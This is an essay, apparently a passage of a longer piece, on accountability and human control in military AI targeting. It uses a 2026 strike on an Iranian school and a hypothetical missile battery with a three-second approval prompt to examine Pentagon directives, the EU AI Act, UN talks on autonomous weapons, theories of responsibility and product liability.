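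The building used to belong to the military base next door. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, described by Defense One (2026), a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The targeting data were about nine years old. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

A UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that the missile had been meant for the base, as Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*. The attackers could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school if they relied on old data. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack.

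People disagree most about AI's part in the strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign said humans were at fault, and officials gave The New York Times a similar account. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an unreleased review had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven.

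These accounts can be reconciled. People left a wrong entry in a database, software may have added it to a list with hundreds of correct ones, and whoever approved the list didn't catch it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much the software contributed.

How much the pace mattered is also uncertain. Oktenli argued in a piece published by RUSI that compressing the targeting cycle into seconds removed the time in which someone would have checked the age of the data. That is plausible, but a slow process can miss the same error. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of mistaken information, and no AI was speeding up the process. One person familiar with the Minab strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the building had been an approved target, listed as a factory. If that approval dated from before the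 war, people had months to catch the mistake, and the pace of the first day removed only their last chance to do so.

Five extra seconds would hardly have helped in either case. It would have been more useful to know when anyone had last confirmed what the building was. A planner could have required a recent confirmation long before the war, for example by barring strikes on any entry without a recent image. Some targeting experts also want software to compare military databases with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. The software would quickly find the few targets that most need a person's time.

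In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the process for choosing targets more than the technology. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions there succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so more careful targeting need not make a force less effective. After 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but it eliminated their positions under Hegseth.

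Checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours, or about one hour for each of those 166 people. Not all of them were trained to read satellite images. Ten minutes won't settle a difficult case, but it might have been enough to notice a fence that had stood there for a decade.

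## What do laws require, and who is responsible for a decision made in seconds?

After a mistaken attack, such as the strike on the school in Minab, people want to know who decided to carry it out. This question is hardest to answer when someone approved the attack but had almost no time to think.

Suppose a missile battery protects a port from drones. One night its software labels an approaching object a hostile drone and asks the operator whether to fire. If nobody answers within three seconds, the battery holds its fire. The operator presses yes after two seconds. The object was a rescue helicopter, and its crew of three die. The manufacturer had warned the armed forces that the software mistakes about one helicopter in fifty for a drone. Four people's decisions led to the shot:

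| Person | Decision | When |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the manufacturer | Had the software label an object hostile when it is 70% sure, instead of 95% | Two years earlier |
| The battery's commander | Cut the time limit for an answer from fifteen seconds to three, because late answers had let drones through in a drill | Six months earlier |
| A staff officer | Removed the second operator from the night shift | Three months earlier |
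| The operator | Pressed yes | That night |

### "Appropriate" human judgment

The Pentagon's main rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that the phrase means broader human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who switches on an automatic mode for one night could therefore comply without judging any single shot.

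The directive is more specific about limits on the machine. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface they can readily understand. These rules protect the terms of a standing authorisation better than they protect a live go/no-go decision.

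Under the directive, senior officials have to approve an *autonomous* weapon before development and again before it enters service. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected is *semi-autonomous* and exempt from the senior review. The port's battery would probably count as semi-autonomous because the operator approved the target, and the definition sets no minimum time for doing so. A three-second prompt could therefore exempt a weapon from the review in which officials might have found the prompt worthless. The general duty to allow appropriate judgment would still apply.

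Some defensive systems are exempt even though they fire by themselves. To qualify, a system must have an operator supervising it, target objects rather than people, and defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The 2023 version added the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. Phalanx, the gun that protects warships from missiles, meets these conditions. Exempting such systems from live approval makes sense because there is no time for it. The case for exempting them from the review is weaker, because the earlier decisions about where and when to switch the gun on matter more when nobody can judge individual shots.

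In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the Pentagon's definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### A right to override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers civilian systems the Act classes as *high-risk*, such as software that screens job applicants or protects critical infrastructure. The Act excludes purely military AI, so it would not cover the port's battery. It might cover the controller in the guard's server room if that controller used AI, since the preamble gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component.

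Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

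Article 14 does not generally require a system to wait for human approval. A controller that floods the room with gas after a countdown could comply as long as the guard can stop it. The right to reverse an output does little good once the gas has reached the cleaner. The article sets no minimum time, but a court could use the word "effectively" to find three seconds too short, because a guard can hardly interpret anything in that time.

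It does leave the decision to act to humans in one case. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on street cameras with a watch list, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule allows exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU institutions agreed on amendments that delay it until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

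### What states agreed in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans cannot delegate legal responsibility to machines (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*). A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

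The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements for a weapon acting by itself. Software should not be able to change the mission significantly without a person, and people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The air base commander had to settle most of the same points in the order for the automatic gun. The draft therefore protected decisions that people make before an attack, but did not require a person to approve each shot.

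The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted tighter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying commuters again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank doesn't change in that way, so an authorisation to attack tanks stays sound for longer.

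The experts adopted their final report in September. It still affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but Russia and the United States insisted on cutting references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reported that the two delegations also removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. That requirement came closest to protecting the human decision on whether to attack each target, although a two-second glance might have satisfied it. According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the report does little more than restate existing law.

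States also disagree about what the remaining wording requires. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide what form human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text does not require constant direct control. In its view, a weapon may act by itself within parameters that a person authorised earlier, including for self-protection.

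In the same transcript, the chair clarified the definition of an autonomous weapon by distinguishing between a specific group of targets that people have picked themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles, and a class of targets within which the machine selects. A weapon that selects within a class remains covered. This distinction is useful because people can find out what is in a particular formation before they attack it, whereas someone who authorises attacks on "enemy vehicles" doesn't know which vehicles the machine will find.

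In November, the treaty's members had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported doing so or were open to it, but members decide by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, it committed them only to "elaborate" one and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this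 a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

On 20 November, the day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a separate understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that Bessent counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, gives a fuller quotation. Bessent said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

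The reported agreement does not appear in any written text and is known from what Bessent told CNBC after the trip. According to Faisal, Bessent stressed that it was separate from the two countries' competition over AI. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Even if both governments meant exactly what Bessent said, the first part requires only that humans have some role. The port's operator was "involved", and so was the engineer who chose the threshold. The second part comes closer to reserving the go/no-go decision for people, but only for major actions. A general who decides to attack a town would satisfy it, even if machines then chose every target in the town.

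In November 2024, Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, reached a narrower agreement with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary. The statement specifies both the action and the decision, so it is much harder to satisfy with a token human role.

### Somebody to blame

One argument for human control is that someone must answer for mistakes. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation in Geneva argued that states need the concept of human control to settle who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks the law. ThePrint reported that the group's chair told Reuters some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, since the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. The port's battery had a person at the button who could be named as responsible, but that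 may not be the right person.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths in it. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon might escape blame if they had warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong target. A commander who accepts the risk of stray artillery shells is responsible for them, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame a commander for a choice the machine made for its own reasons. He also thought it made no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it. Since this leaves no one to hold responsible, a problem known as the *responsibility gap*, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

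At the port, the manufacturer gave its warning and a human approved the target. Sparrow's argument does not strictly apply, because it was about weapons that choose their own targets. But the operator had no real chance to find out what the object was, so human approval does not seem to have closed the responsibility gap.

But the commander is a better candidate for responsibility than Sparrow claims. The battery's software did not act for reasons of its own, and the manufacturer had disclosed its error rate. An officer who uses it near a helicopter route is therefore in much the same position as one who fires artillery known to scatter. The responsibility gap Sparrow describes would be harder to close for a machine whose mistakes nobody could have estimated in advance.

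The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish is more worried about blame landing on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the nearest operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technical system and its makers at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light told the operators only that the plant had sent it the signal to close. Early accounts stressed human error. (The guard in the server room would face the same trap with a light that showed the order to close the flaps and not their position.)

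After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame if she was watching television, as investigators found. But it was Uber that had programmed the car to wait a second before braking and cut the crew from two people to one.

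The port's operator fits Elish's description better, because the operator was not watching television. The log will accurately record that the operator authorised the shot. Safety investigators sometimes use a *substitution test*, which asks whether another person with similar training would have done the same in the operator's place. If 95 out of 100 trained operators would have pressed yes, punishing this one won't protect the next helicopter. If most would have noticed a rescue symbol on the screen and refused, the operator deserves part of the blame.

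Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the *tracking* condition, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

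The battery fails the tracking condition because neither the software nor a person with two seconds could respond to the strongest reason not to fire, which was that the object was carrying rescuers. The operator probably fails the tracing condition, since they knew neither the threshold nor the error rate. The commander might meet it, having read the manufacturer's warning and chosen the three seconds. So pressing a button is not enough for meaningful control, and it isn't always necessary. A gun that fires without live approval could satisfy both conditions if it reliably held fire for helicopters and a commander understood it and answered for it.

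These conditions are more useful than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because an investigator can check them, but they leave open whose reasons count. If the commander wants every possible drone shot down whatever the risk to other aircraft, a battery that fires at anything responds very well to the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by counting only *relevant moral* reasons, so people still have to argue about which reasons those are.

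### Who chose the three seconds?

All three accounts trace responsibility to people who decided earlier, who had months to think, could run tests, and determined how much the operator could do. The law of war already partly supports this view. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Very little was feasible for the operator in three seconds. The commander could have restored the fifteen-second limit, asked for a second operator or had the rescue service's flight plans loaded.

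Responsibility may be spread so thinly that nobody feels it. Suppose a 95% threshold, a second operator and a fifteen-second limit would each have independently caught half of all mistaken targets. With all three, one mistake in eight gets through. The engineer's choice raises that to one in four, the commander's raises it to one in two, and the staff officer's lets them all through. Each choice doubled the risk, but the staff officer's added 50 percentage points and the engineer's only 12.5, purely because of the order in which they acted. Each can also truthfully say that the other two safeguards should have been in place.

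An organisation can prevent some of this by naming one person who must approve the threshold, the time limit and the staffing together, and who has the power to change them. That person can answer for choices that together leave no working safeguard, though not for an error the manufacturer concealed. Without the power to change those choices, the named person would be just a more senior person to blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

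These people are criminally liable only in extreme cases. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about a helicopter usually isn't one. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but not if the operator committed no crime. Employers and armed forces can still dismiss or discipline people for carelessness, which requires much less proof.

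### When a product makes the decision

Product liability depends instead on whether the machine was defective. In an American claim about a car's automatic brake, the injured person usually has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a feasible safer design. The court can then examine the brake's detection threshold. The maker may be liable both for a brake that failed to act and for one that acted without cause, and nobody has to identify a person who approved the decision.

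When a human shares control with an AI, a jury may divide the fault between the human and the manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida drove through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking. In 2025, a jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. A manufacturer may therefore benefit from adding a confirmation button, even one that prevents no accidents, if juries then shift fault to whoever pressed it.

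By contrast, a US federal law of 2000 shields most people who use a public defibrillator in an emergency from being sued, so that fear of blame won't stop them. But federal approval can also shield medical device manufacturers. When faulty wires in Medtronic's implanted defibrillators gave some patients needless shocks, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the approval blocked the patients' claims, though Medtronic still paid to settle many of them.

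The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. If a product is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely. A liable manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even if someone else, such as an operator who made a mistake, contributed to the harm, so it has less incentive to add a useless button.

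Weapons are mostly exempt from these rules. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996, the government agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting liability.

Rebecca Crootof has proposed what she calls *war torts*, under which a state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons even if no individual was at fault. The families of the helicopter's crew would not have to prove what the operator could have seen in two seconds. The state would also have a financial reason to reconsider the three-second limit, although the cost might be too small to influence a rich country at war.
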